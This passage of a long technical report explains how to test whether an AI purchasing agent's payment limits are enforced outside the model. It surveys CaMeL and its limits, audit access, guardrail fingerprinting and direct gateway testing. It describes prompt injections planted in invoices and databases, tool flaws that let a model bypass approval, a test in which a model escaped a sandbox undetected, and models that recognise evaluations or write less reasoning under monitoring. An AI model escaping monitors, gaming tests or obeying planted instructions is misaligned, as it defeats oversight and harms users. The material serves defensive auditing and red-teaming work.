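None of these fully solves the problem of a payee whose details arrive on an invoice. The agent legitimately needs the account number, but it comes from a document that an attacker may have written. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* lists this among the cases its monitor doesn't settle. A stricter gate would allow payments only to payees that the user has named. *NOMOS* (2026) found that this adds little burden to tasks such as payments, where the user normally names the target, but a prohibitive one where the agent has to discover the target by reading. A purchasing agent that works through a pile of invoices has to find its payees this way, so its vendor will be tempted to relax the gate.

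A model can get around a per-payment limit by splitting a $27,000 invoice into three calls for $9,000, each with a truthful amount. AWS's rule language excludes "stateful operations", which keeps rules fast and easy to analyze but means that a rule cannot add up earlier payments, so another component has to keep the total. AP2 provides for cumulative budgets and a maximum number of payments. *Agenra* counts each permitted attempt against a quota even if nobody knows whether it succeeded, which may block some legitimate payments but won't undercount.

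A language model may also have written the rule, since several products, including AWS's, use one to help turn a plain English sentence into a formal rule. *NOMOS* treats such rules as untrusted because some look right but never take effect on the tool they are meant to govern. Without a check for this defect, attacks succeeded in 14.3%, 2.1% and 7.3% of cases in three sets of tasks. AWS validates generated rules against the list of tools and searches them for logical errors, such as a rule that allows everything. This catches many mistakes, but a valid rule can still read the wrong field.

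### CaMeL, a guarantee stated with its limits

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a defense against prompt injection that doesn't rely on the model to resist the attack. It is a useful example for vendors because its guarantee is narrow and its exclusions are known.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any outside documents. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads those documents and extracts values from them, such as an account number. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call.

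*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a step that the plan doesn't contain. If the purchasing agent used CaMeL, a hidden instruction in an invoice could not add a payment to the plan, but it could still change the account number that the quarantined model extracts. To stop a payment to the changed account, someone would have to write a policy for the payment tool.

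CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request, the system prompt and some tools are trustworthy. Its policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to requirements such as closing every ticket before the task ends. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that CaMeL does not inspect the text it shows the user. A summary of a malicious PDF might therefore repeat an instruction to forward a file to a fake finance address, and an employee might follow it. Information can also leak through side channels. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits.

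Peters-Gill and colleagues showed another limit by connecting three agents that each ran CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker's address. Each agent followed a plan based on instructions it took to be trusted, but nothing ensured that the system as a whole acted only on trusted instructions.

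The protection also makes agents less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. On a separate benchmark with planted attacks, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The researchers had not enabled any policies for tool calls, so the attack figures cover only the guarantee about the plan.

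Other completion figures for CaMeL vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on the same benchmark. The rerun needed adapters to fit the code to the benchmark, which may explain part of the gap. Buyers should ask which model, settings and code version produced a vendor's completion figure.

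### What each level of access can settle

The access a vendor grants determines how many of the eight statements an outsider can check. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activations, and grey-box access includes only some of this information. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation and internal test results.

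Outside-the-box material matters most for testing a claim of external enforcement, and it comes in stages. Most of the debate about audits concerns the model's weights, but an auditor can learn almost nothing about a payment gateway from them.

| Access | What it can settle for the purchasing agent | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether a particular forbidden payment goes through | Which component stopped it, and what happens on other routes |
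| Test account with logs, settings and design documents | Which rule ran, which fields it read, whether it was enforcing, and who may change it | Payments that never reached the gateway, and differences from customers' accounts |
| Source code | How the gateway decides, where each field comes from, and what happens after a timeout | Whether the vendor runs this code with these settings |
| On-site inspection | Which credentials exist, who holds them, and how the live system is set up | Changes after the inspectors leave |

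Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. A careful model makes this separation harder, as the *Parallax* tests showed. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models real digital money and 80 payment tasks. Three of the models passed 79 tasks without a payment or budget error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks that tested budgeting but only 7 of the 26 with dishonest sellers, so a buyer who tried only ordinary purchases would have greatly overestimated it. The benchmark's makers also operate the gateway they used to run the models.

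Logs can resolve many of the questions that black-box tests leave open, but they cannot show that every action went through the gateway. Nandi and colleagues constructed pairs of payment histories with identical reports and record numbers, but one history in each pair also included a payment that had bypassed the service. Any auditing rule based only on those records must produce the same result for both histories. For the purchasing agent, an auditor could compare the gateway's log with the bank's statement, which should list every payment from the account, including any that bypassed the gateway.

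Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. But the paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and polluted less during them than on the road.

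In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of a model's interior each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access for estimating a classifier's bias. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Both tasks audited small classifiers, so the results don't transfer directly to payment gateways. They do suggest that a buyer who suspects manipulated evidence should ask for deeper access before paying for thousands more queries.

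*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a stronger position and defines the auditing of leading AI developers as work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Vendors object that such access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that inspectors can work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, as they do in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Alternatively, auditors can develop their tests on a mock version of the system, and the company can then run those tests on the real one.

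On-site access can still be narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats time as a dimension of access, separate from access to the model and information about it. An auditor should report all three so that readers can tell what the auditor had a chance to find.

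### Documents to request first

Documents are easier for a vendor to provide than source code or a site visit, and they show a tester where to look. A general security certificate is a poor substitute for them. The US government's catalog of security controls includes the reference monitor, in terms close to Anderson's, but CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that none of the catalog's standard baselines includes it. A vendor can therefore meet even the baseline for high-risk systems without having a reference monitor.

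For the purchasing agent, a buyer should ask for these documents, roughly in this order:

1. A diagram of every route by which money can leave the account, with the credential that each route uses. It should include support tools and recovery scripts.
2. The full text of the rule, with the source of each field it reads: a signed token, a database or the model.
3. An export of the live settings for the buyer's own account and plan, including any log-only modes.
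4. A list of the people and programs that can change the rule, the approved payees or the settings, with a log of past changes.
5. A description of what happens when the gateway times out, crashes or loses a reply, with the results of the latest test of each.
6. The vendor's list of routes, product tiers and types of attack that the safeguard does not cover.
7. The findings of the vendor's own tests and of any outside penetration test, including the problems it has not yet fixed.

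## What an outsider can infer from the system's responses

A tester with only a customer account can learn something from how a product refuses. Suppose the tester gives the purchasing agent a $12,000 invoice from an unapproved supplier, and the agent replies that it can't make the payment. The model may have declined on its own, a guardrail may have stopped the invoice before the model read it, or the gateway may have rejected the payment after the model requested it. Only a rejection by the gateway supports the vendor's claim.

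The wording of a reply rarely shows whether a safeguard outside the model blocked a request. An agent's harness usually passes a tool's error message back to the model, which explains it to the customer in its own words, so a real block by the gateway can read like the model's own refusal. A model can also write that the gateway rejected a payment that the model never requested. Asking the agent which component intervened is unreliable too, because models know little about their own setup. Cai, Shi and colleagues asked four open models for technical facts about themselves, such as their size, and the models succeeded less than 5% of the time (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025).

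### Signs of a separate component

Besides text, an API's reply usually contains fields such as a status code, which shows whether the request succeeded, and a stop reason, which shows why the text ended, for instance because the model finished or reached a length limit. Ordinary software fills in these fields, so a documented code that appears only when a particular rule blocks a request is good evidence of a separate component. But the customer has to trust the vendor's account of what the code means. The harness could search the model's answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and set the code itself, and a code named "refusal" might cover both the model's own decisions and a classifier's.

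Some APIs also return the probability the model gave each token. A refusal the model wrote comes with these probabilities, while a message inserted by other software normally does not. The vendor can fake this sign too. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can store such data and return it later.

Response time can show that a request never reached the model. If ordinary requests take two seconds to produce a first word and forbidden ones fail within 50 milliseconds, a check in front of the model probably stopped them. The tester should time many requests of similar length and compare the delay before the first word, because refusals are short and finish early whichever component wrote them. The method works poorly with small, fast models, because normal internet delays can hide the difference. Cai and colleagues measured 65 milliseconds to the first token for an 8-billion-parameter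 model on one graphics processor. A stored answer to a repeated question would also arrive quickly. A slow block doesn't show that the model refused, because a gateway that checks tool calls can act only after the model has run.

Text that disappears after being displayed is stronger evidence of a separate component, because a model writes one token at a time and cannot take back what the app has already shown. The app of the Chinese company DeepSeek has server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). An answer that only stops is weaker evidence, since the model may have ended it early or reached its length limit, or the connection may have dropped. Overwriting also shows that the filter acted after the user could have read part of the answer. A payment check that acted this late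 could not stop the money from leaving the account.

Identical block messages can come from fixed code or from the model's training. A model that picks its words at random should vary its refusals, unless training has taught it stock answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's R1 model from its downloadable weights and found that it answered many political questions with standardized statements and no visible reasoning. A vendor can also disguise a filter by having a model write a new refusal each time the filter blocks something.

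The last sign is stability. A rule that depends only on the account number and the amount gives the same result when the tester rewords the invoice, translates it into Hungarian or switches to another model. Behavioral limits often vary with such changes. A trained classifier outside the model may vary too, as Microsoft's warning about languages shows, so an unstable block can still come from an external component. Instability would contradict a claim that the component is a fixed rule, unless the model sometimes refuses before the rule runs. Stability doesn't prove that there is a rule, because a capable model with the $10,000 limit in its prompt can apply it correctly in many languages.

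### How much 200 blocks prove

Suppose the purchasing agent blocks a forbidden payment in all 200 attempts. The tester can compare how probable this result is under each explanation. A working hard limit blocks every attempt, so the probability is 1. If a model refuses 98% of the time, independently on each attempt, the probability is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 57, meaning the result is about 57 times as likely under a hard limit. A tester who had considered the two explanations equally likely should now assign the hard limit a probability of about 98%.

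The ratio collapses if the alternative is a better-trained model.

| Model's refusal rate | Chance of 200 blocks in 200 attempts | Likelihood ratio in favor of a hard limit | Attempts needed to reach 57 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.8% | 57 to 1 | 200 |
| 99% | 13% | 7.5 to 1 | about 400 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 to 1 | about 4,000 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 1.02 to 1 | about 40,000 |

Counting refusals therefore cannot show whether a well-trained model or a hard rule is responsible. However many attempts the tester makes, a reliable enough model would explain the result almost as well as a hard rule would. With 200 blocks in 200 attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate under the test's conditions is below about 1.5%. That may satisfy a buyer who only wants to know how often the product fails on ordinary invoices, but it doesn't show that failure is impossible.

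The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Sending one invoice 200 times mostly measures the model's response to that invoice, and Leong's file-deletion tests showed how much failure rates can change with the wording. Two hundred different invoices would be better evidence, though they may still share a limitation, such as all being in English.

A tester can learn more by changing the conditions than by adding attempts. Many APIs let customers set the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If the odds between two tokens are a to 1 at temperature 1, they become a^(1/T) to 1 at temperature T. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time at temperature 1, and the choice between refusing and paying depends on a single token. At temperature 2, its odds of refusing fall from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1, so it refuses about 97% of the time. If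 200 attempts at this setting were all blocked, the result would favor a hard limit by about 500 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 at temperature 1.

Raising the temperature also has limits. At temperature 2, a model that normally fails once in a million attempts would still refuse 99.9% of the time, which brings the ratio back to 1.2 to 1. High temperatures can also garble a tool call so badly that no payment goes through, which looks like a block, so the tester should check that permitted payments still succeed at the same setting. Many finished products hide the setting, and only 7 of the 11 API providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 gave full control over such parameters.

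Refusals can also make a weak external safeguard look strong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused in 64% of all its runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. A tester who counted refusals as successes for the safeguard would then conclude that the sandbox and monitor stopped or caught about 84% of escapes, although they stopped or caught only 55% of actual attempts.

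### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights

DeepSeek offers R1 through its own app and also publishes the model's weights, which anyone can run on a separate machine. A private copy doesn't use the company's servers, so any refusal there must come from the weights or from settings that the tester controls. Comparing the two versions can show whether a refusal in the app comes from the model's training or from a filter outside the model.

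Naseh and colleagues first needed questions that R1 refuses but other models answer. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was unsuitable because many were harmful requests that most models would reject, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the set. They instead took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions from Twitter, Reddit and a language model. They discarded questions that any of three comparison models flagged as unsafe and kept the remaining ones that R1 censored, about 10,030.

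R1 gave a standardized positive statement about China in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%. It skipped its usual written reasoning in both kinds of response. The questions were chosen because R1 censored them, so these figures don't measure how often it censors political questions in general. The responses do show that training alone can produce both stock answers and flat refusals. The censorship was also fragile, as behavioral safeguards often are, and the researchers' jailbreak bypassed it in about 97.86% of samples. *Six misconceptions about large language models* adds that independent groups have reduced R1's political refusals through further training while keeping its ability to reason.

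The app uses the server-side filters in addition to this training. A tester who asks both versions the same question can interpret the results as follows.

| Hosted app | Downloaded weights | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuse | Training is enough to explain the refusal, though a filter may exist as well |
| Refuses | Answer | The company has added something, such as a filter, a system prompt or further training |
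| Answers | Refuse | The app runs a different version of the model, or its prompt loosens the limit |

If the app refuses a request that a private copy of the model answers, the comparison doesn't identify what the company added. If the app shows text and then overwrites it, that would point to a filter, because neither a prompt nor further training can remove words already on the screen. The tester should use the same model version in both places and run the private copy at full precision, since compressed copies can behave differently.

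Differences between a model's reasoning and its answer are harder to interpret. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 99 topics that DeepSeek-R1 censored most often. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more keywords related to the question than the final answer. The paper concludes that the censorship is part of how the model generates text. That conclusion fits the results from the downloaded weights, but the keyword counts alone are weak evidence for it. An output filter that edited answers could produce the same pattern. Answers also tend to be shorter than the reasoning, so they would contain fewer keywords anyway.

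A tester could make the same comparison for the purchasing agent if its vendor had built it on an open-weight model. Suppose the bare model, given the same invoices and a dummy payment tool, requests the forbidden payment in 30 of 100 runs, while the product never pays. Something the vendor added must be stopping the payments, but it could be either a careful system prompt or a gateway. For closed models, *Six misconceptions about large language models* calls the boundary between the weights' behavior and external filtering "empirically opaque", which is mostly right, although outsiders can sometimes detect a filter by its mistakes.

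### Identifying a guardrail by its mistakes

Trained guardrails sometimes flag harmless text, and different guardrails flag different harmless text. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in a method called AP-Test, which tests whether a product contains a particular guardrail. AP-Test automatically searches for harmless inputs that this guardrail flags but other guardrails and models let through. If the product refuses these inputs, it probably contains the guardrail.

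AP-Test checks two positions. To find a guardrail that screens inputs, the tester sends the inputs directly. To find one that screens outputs, the tester asks the product to repeat each input word for word, so that the text reaches the output check as part of the model's answer. The result is a match score:

match score = (min(r, rₜ) / rₜ)^λ

Here r is the share of test inputs that the product refuses, and rₜ is the share that the candidate guardrail flags when the tester runs it alone. Yang and colleagues set λ to 2 and counted any score above 0.5 as a match. If a guardrail flags 49 of 50 inputs and the product refuses 40 of them, the score is (40/49)², or about 0.67. So a match requires the product to refuse at least 71% as many inputs as the guardrail flags.

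The researchers tested for WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard, all open-source guardrails. They built 11 agents on each of two base models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. One agent in each group had no guardrail, and the other ten each had a different one. AP-Test classified every agent correctly, in both the input and the output position. It also classified all 36 agents correctly in a further test that combined different input and output guardrails.

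The scores were usually far apart. Among the Llama-based agents, the one with WildGuard at the input scored 1.00 on the inputs designed for WildGuard, and no other agent scored above 0.05. Output guardrails were harder to tell apart because the model had to repeat the text accurately. At the output, an agent with LlamaGuard3 scored 0.44 on the test for LlamaGuard2, not far below the threshold.

The method depends on inputs that only one guardrail flags. When Yang and colleagues left out the step that keeps other guardrails from reacting, an agent protected only by WildGuard refused 86% of the inputs meant for LlamaGuard3. LlamaGuard3 itself flagged 98%, so the formula gives a score of about 0.77, which falsely indicates that the agent uses LlamaGuard3. A tester should therefore try the inputs on several known guardrails before using them on a product.

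AP-Test covers only open-source guardrails based on trained models, and their derivatives. Two guardrails that other developers fine-tuned from LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for LlamaGuard, so a match may indicate a guardrail related to the candidate. Yang and colleagues excluded rule-based filters, and they describe fully proprietary guardrails as harder to identify. A low score therefore doesn't show that a product has no guardrail. The researchers also built the test agents themselves, and commercial products may combine more components.

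For the purchasing agent, a match would show that a classifier screens some text, but it would give no information about the fixed rule that is supposed to stop payments. It could also mislead a buyer if the vendor had trained the main model to copy the guardrail's decisions, because the model might have learned the same mistakes. Attackers can use the result too, since once they know which open-source guardrail a product uses, they can study it on their own machines. Testers should therefore report the result to the vendor privately.

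### Which prompt and which model the product uses

If a limit exists only in the system prompt, a tester may be able to detect that prompt's influence on the product's answers. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for companies that suspect a competitor of copying their prompt. The prompt's owner records how a model answers a set of questions with the prompt in place, then checks whether the suspect product's answers are closer to that record than to an unrelated baseline.

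Across 288,000 responses from four model families, the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in output. When both products used the same model, a test for copied system prompts achieved an AUC of 0.876, meaning that a real copy would score higher than an unrelated product about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paraphrasing the prompt did not defeat the test, but adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a benchmark with short, structured answers.

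An auditor could use the same method on a prompt that the vendor had disclosed or a researcher had extracted. A match would show that the text is probably in use and that the model itself may be applying the limit, though a gateway could be applying it too. A failed match would mean little, because one sentence can easily disrupt the test.

A tester with a private copy of an open-weight model can check whether an API behaves like the unmodified model without knowing the prompt. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer from the API and 100 from their own copy for each of 100 ordinary questions. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to the copy, then find where the API's answer ranks among the copy's 100. If the two systems are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the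 ranks should spread evenly across the 100 questions; if they cluster, the systems differ.

The researchers simulated a provider that secretly altered some share of its answers, and averaged the detection rate over all shares from none to all. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training, which change its behavior broadly. A prompt that added only a payment limit would not change most ordinary answers, so a tester would have to ask about payments to have much chance of detecting it.

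The identity of the model matters too, since earlier refusal counts no longer apply if the vendor moves the purchasing agent to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting such a switch, and found each of them easy to evade:

- Trained classifiers can often tell different models apart by their style. They did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model.
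- Asking a model its name fails when a system prompt tells it to give another name.
- Benchmark scores barely change under compression. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one standard test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of outputs did no better than chance when the substitute handled only 20% of requests.

A provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. The ordinary questions that Zhu and colleagues use make this harder, though they have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works. Their test also often misses compressed models. At a target false-alarm rate of 0.05, its average detection rate was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions.

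Honest providers can also fail these tests. An older statistical test flagged one provider's copy of the Mistral model in every trial because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. Token probabilities give stronger evidence than text, according to Cai and colleagues, but four of the eleven providers they surveyed did not return them.

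Most of these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, which an outsider cannot get for a closed model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead compares an API with its own earlier behavior. This can reveal a change but not its cause, which might be new training, compression or an edited system prompt. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from 10 families, tries to estimate what share of requests went to a substitute model.

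If a change of model sharply alters the purchasing agent's general answers but its payment limit still applies at the same amount, with the same error code, the limit is more likely to be enforced outside the model. This doesn't rule out a behavioral limit, because the vendor may have carried the old system prompt over to the new model.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that the product behaves much the same in a test as in ordinary use. A language model may recognize a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor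 was watching.

These findings are part of a wider trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

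A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic scored transcripts of its behavioral audits using tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. A buyer therefore can't use the 43% figure to work out how many refusals would disappear in ordinary use.

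Good behavior in a test is therefore weak evidence that a behavioral safeguard will work in deployment. A fixed rule in a gateway gives the same decision whether or not the model suspects a test, but a suspicious model may never request the forbidden payment, which leaves the rule untested. Testers can reduce this problem by using an ordinary customer account, realistic invoices and a normal mix of permitted payments. They can't be sure that these measures fool the model, which is a strong reason to send forbidden payment requests directly to the gateway.

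## Testing the enforcement layer directly and looking for ways around it

A tester with the vendor's permission and a test account can use a short script, instead of the purchasing agent's model, to request the forbidden payment.

Permission for the test should be in writing and name the systems, accounts and dates, because unauthorized testing may be illegal. The test account needs the same plan and settings as the buyer's real account. Its payment service should connect to the bank's test environment, which records payments in a ledger without moving money.

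### Replacing the model with a script

The tester connects the harness to a small program instead of the model. The program always returns a tool call the tester has chosen, in the format the model would use. Some products already allow this. AWS's *Security and access controls* explains that a caller of AWS's agent harness can redirect a request to a different model or provider. AWS lists this as a risk because a customer who forwards outsiders' requests without filtering them lets those outsiders redirect requests too. An authorized tester can use the same feature to connect the program.

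The script first requests a payment that the rule permits, such as $50 to an approved supplier. If this fails, the test setup is faulty, and a later failure would not show that the limit works. The script then requests $12,000 for an unapproved payee, and the tester checks the bank's ledger to see whether the payment went out, because software can report an error after sending the money. Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference* similarly advises its customers to check both the decision and its effect. An allowed action should run exactly once, and a denied one should not run at all.

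If the ledger shows no payment, something outside the model stopped it, because neither training nor the system prompt affects a script. The tester still has to find out what did. AWS's *Errors* lists two refusals with the status code 403. One means the policy engine denied the request, and the other means the caller lacked permission for the operation. A tester who records only the code could conclude that the payment rule blocked the request when the cause was a badly configured test account.

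A clearer test is to switch off enforcement in the test account and repeat the request. If the $12,000 payment now goes through, the rule had been blocking it. If it still fails, another component is responsible and the rule remains untested. On AWS's gateway, the tester would put the whole rule engine into log-only mode. Removing a single rule can block more requests, because AWS's engine denies any request that no rule permits. In AWS's example, a rule lets a refund agent issue refunds below $500. Without that rule or another that permits refunds, the agent should be unable to issue any. AWS also warns that edits to a rule take a few seconds to apply, so a request sent immediately afterwards may still be checked against the old version.

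Some vendors won't let a tester replace the model but will agree to delete the safety instructions from its prompt, which is a weaker test. If the forbidden payment then goes through, no outside layer was blocking it on that route. If it doesn't, the model may have refused because of its training, so the tester has learned little about the gateway.

Once the basic block works, the script can try harder cases:

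- $10,000.00 and $10,000.01, to find where the limit starts
- three payments of $4,000 to the same unapproved account within 30 days
- $12,000 to an unapproved account with the category "approved"

The false category is the most useful of these, because a single request shows whether the gateway relies on the model's own label.

The script should also fill in every field that the tool accepts, including those that ordinary requests leave empty. AWS has published security bulletins about tools for Strands Agents, its open-source kit for building agents. One tool runs operating-system commands and asks a person to approve each command first. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), the model could also set a parameter for running without interaction, so a prompt injection could bypass the approval. Another tool makes web requests, and operators could restrict a password or token to approved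 hosts. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) reports that this tool let the model control the proxy settings, which undermined the restriction. Both checks were ordinary code outside the model, but they depended on settings that the model could change. A script that sent only the payee, category and amount would miss the same fault in a payment tool with a forgotten "skip review" field.

### Stopping the gateway

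Next, the tester stops the gateway to see what happens without the enforcement layer, and has the script repeat the $50 payment request that succeeded a few minutes earlier. If the payment fails, the route depends on the gateway and fails closed. If it succeeds, either the payment service fails open or this route never used the gateway. The payment service's log should show which, because a service that fails open will have tried to contact the gateway first.

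A permitted payment is a better test here than a forbidden one, because a forbidden one might fail for some other reason. If the permitted payment goes through with the gateway down, the tester can then send the $12,000 request to see how much protection is left.

A complete stop is the easiest failure for software to handle, so the tester should try others. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends causing a timeout or server error during an active session and confirming that the product stops safely and logs the failure. For the purchasing agent, the tester could also make the list of approved accounts unavailable while the gateway keeps running. A rule that treats the missing list as empty will block all payments, while one that skips the check will allow payments to any account. Arcjet's test plan includes a similar case, in which sensitive tools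 should not run if a rule's input is missing or has the wrong type. Developers can automate some of this work with the chaos testing tools now included in Strands Agents, which cause failures on purpose to show how a system copes.

The payment service may cache earlier approvals for a few minutes. If it does, payments will continue until those approvals expire, and a one-minute outage would make the system appear to fail open. The tester should keep the gateway down for longer than any cached approval lasts and note when payments stop. After the restart, the ledger should show that each delayed payment was checked against the rule and left the account only once.

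If many customers share a gateway, the vendor will not shut it down for a test. The vendor can instead cut the connection for the test account alone or run the test on a separate copy of the system. Results from a copy apply to the real product only if the two have the same settings, and whether the gateway fails open or closed is often a setting, so the tester should ask for exports of both configurations.

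For the purchasing agent, the possible results mean the following.

| Test | No payment in the ledger | Payment in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Script requests $12,000 for an unapproved payee | Something outside the model blocks this route | The limit depended on the model |
| Same request, with the rule engine in log-only mode | Another component was blocking it, so the rule is untested | The rule had been blocking it |
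| Same request, with the payee labeled "approved" | The gateway probably checks the account itself | The limit depends on the model's labels |
| Real model without its safety prompt | The rule or the model's training may be responsible | No outside layer guards this route |
| Script requests a permitted payment while the gateway is down | The route fails closed | The route fails open or bypasses the gateway |

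### Listing every route to the bank account

These tests all cover one route. To find other routes, the tester should start at the bank and list every credential that can move money from the account, then every program and person able to use each one. The vendor's diagram helps, but the bank keeps its own list of authorized users and keys, which may include some that the vendor forgot.

| Route | How to test it |
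|---|---|
| Web app | Enter a forbidden payment by hand, then repeat it with the script |
| API | Send the same request on each plan and each supported version |
| Another company's cloud | Repeat all the tests on the copy sold there, which may have its own settings |
| Background jobs | Schedule a forbidden payment, and make a failed payment retry |
| Administrator and support accounts | Attempt the payment with staff permissions and check the log |
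| Other tools with the bank credential | Ask a refund or payroll tool to send the money |

Background jobs are easy to overlook because nobody watches them run. AI in Testing Daily points out that a background job can call an AI model directly and skip the safety gateway unless the system blocks direct calls. Similarly, if a payment service accepts requests from any program on the company's network, a nightly job can bypass the gateway even if nobody intended it to.

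AWS's agent service has several routes to the same agent, with separate documented API calls for sending it a request, running a command in its session and opening a command shell there. Anyone who gets past the login can use every tool configured on the agent's harness. AWS's rules on actions such as payments apply only to tools behind its gateway, so they would not cover a payment tool that a developer attached directly to the harness.

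The protection can also depend on how a user logs in. When callers log in to AWS's harness with AWS account credentials, the harness doesn't pass each user's identity to the tools, so the tools can't obtain credentials limited to that user. Suppose the purchasing agent relied on such credentials to ensure that a junior employee could move only small sums. The limit could work for employees who log in through the company's identity provider but not apply to a program that logs in with an AWS key. The tester should send the forbidden request using both login methods.

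Some tools can call other tools, so a tester should try to reach the payment tool through any tool that can call it. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) concerns a Strands tool that asks the operator for approval before running Python code. In versions before 0.8.5, a flaw made it possible to bypass that approval. The same package includes a batch tool that calls several others in one request. A tool that runs code needs its own entry in the inventory if the code can contact the payment service.

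A more drastic test can find routes that nobody listed. The vendor obtains a new bank credential, gives it only to the payment service and cancels the old one. Any other program that relied on the old credential will fail, and its owner will complain, which is why administrators call this a scream test. The test can interrupt legitimate payments such as payroll, so the company needs a quick way to restore them. A job that runs once a month may not fail until up to a month after the change.

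Nobody can prove that an inventory of routes to the bank is complete. Comparing the gateway's log with the bank statement will expose a missed route, but only after someone has used it. The vendor can make the search easier by removing routes. If there is only one credential, only one service holds it, and the bank accepts orders only from that service's network address, the tester has far fewer places to look.

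### CoreBreak

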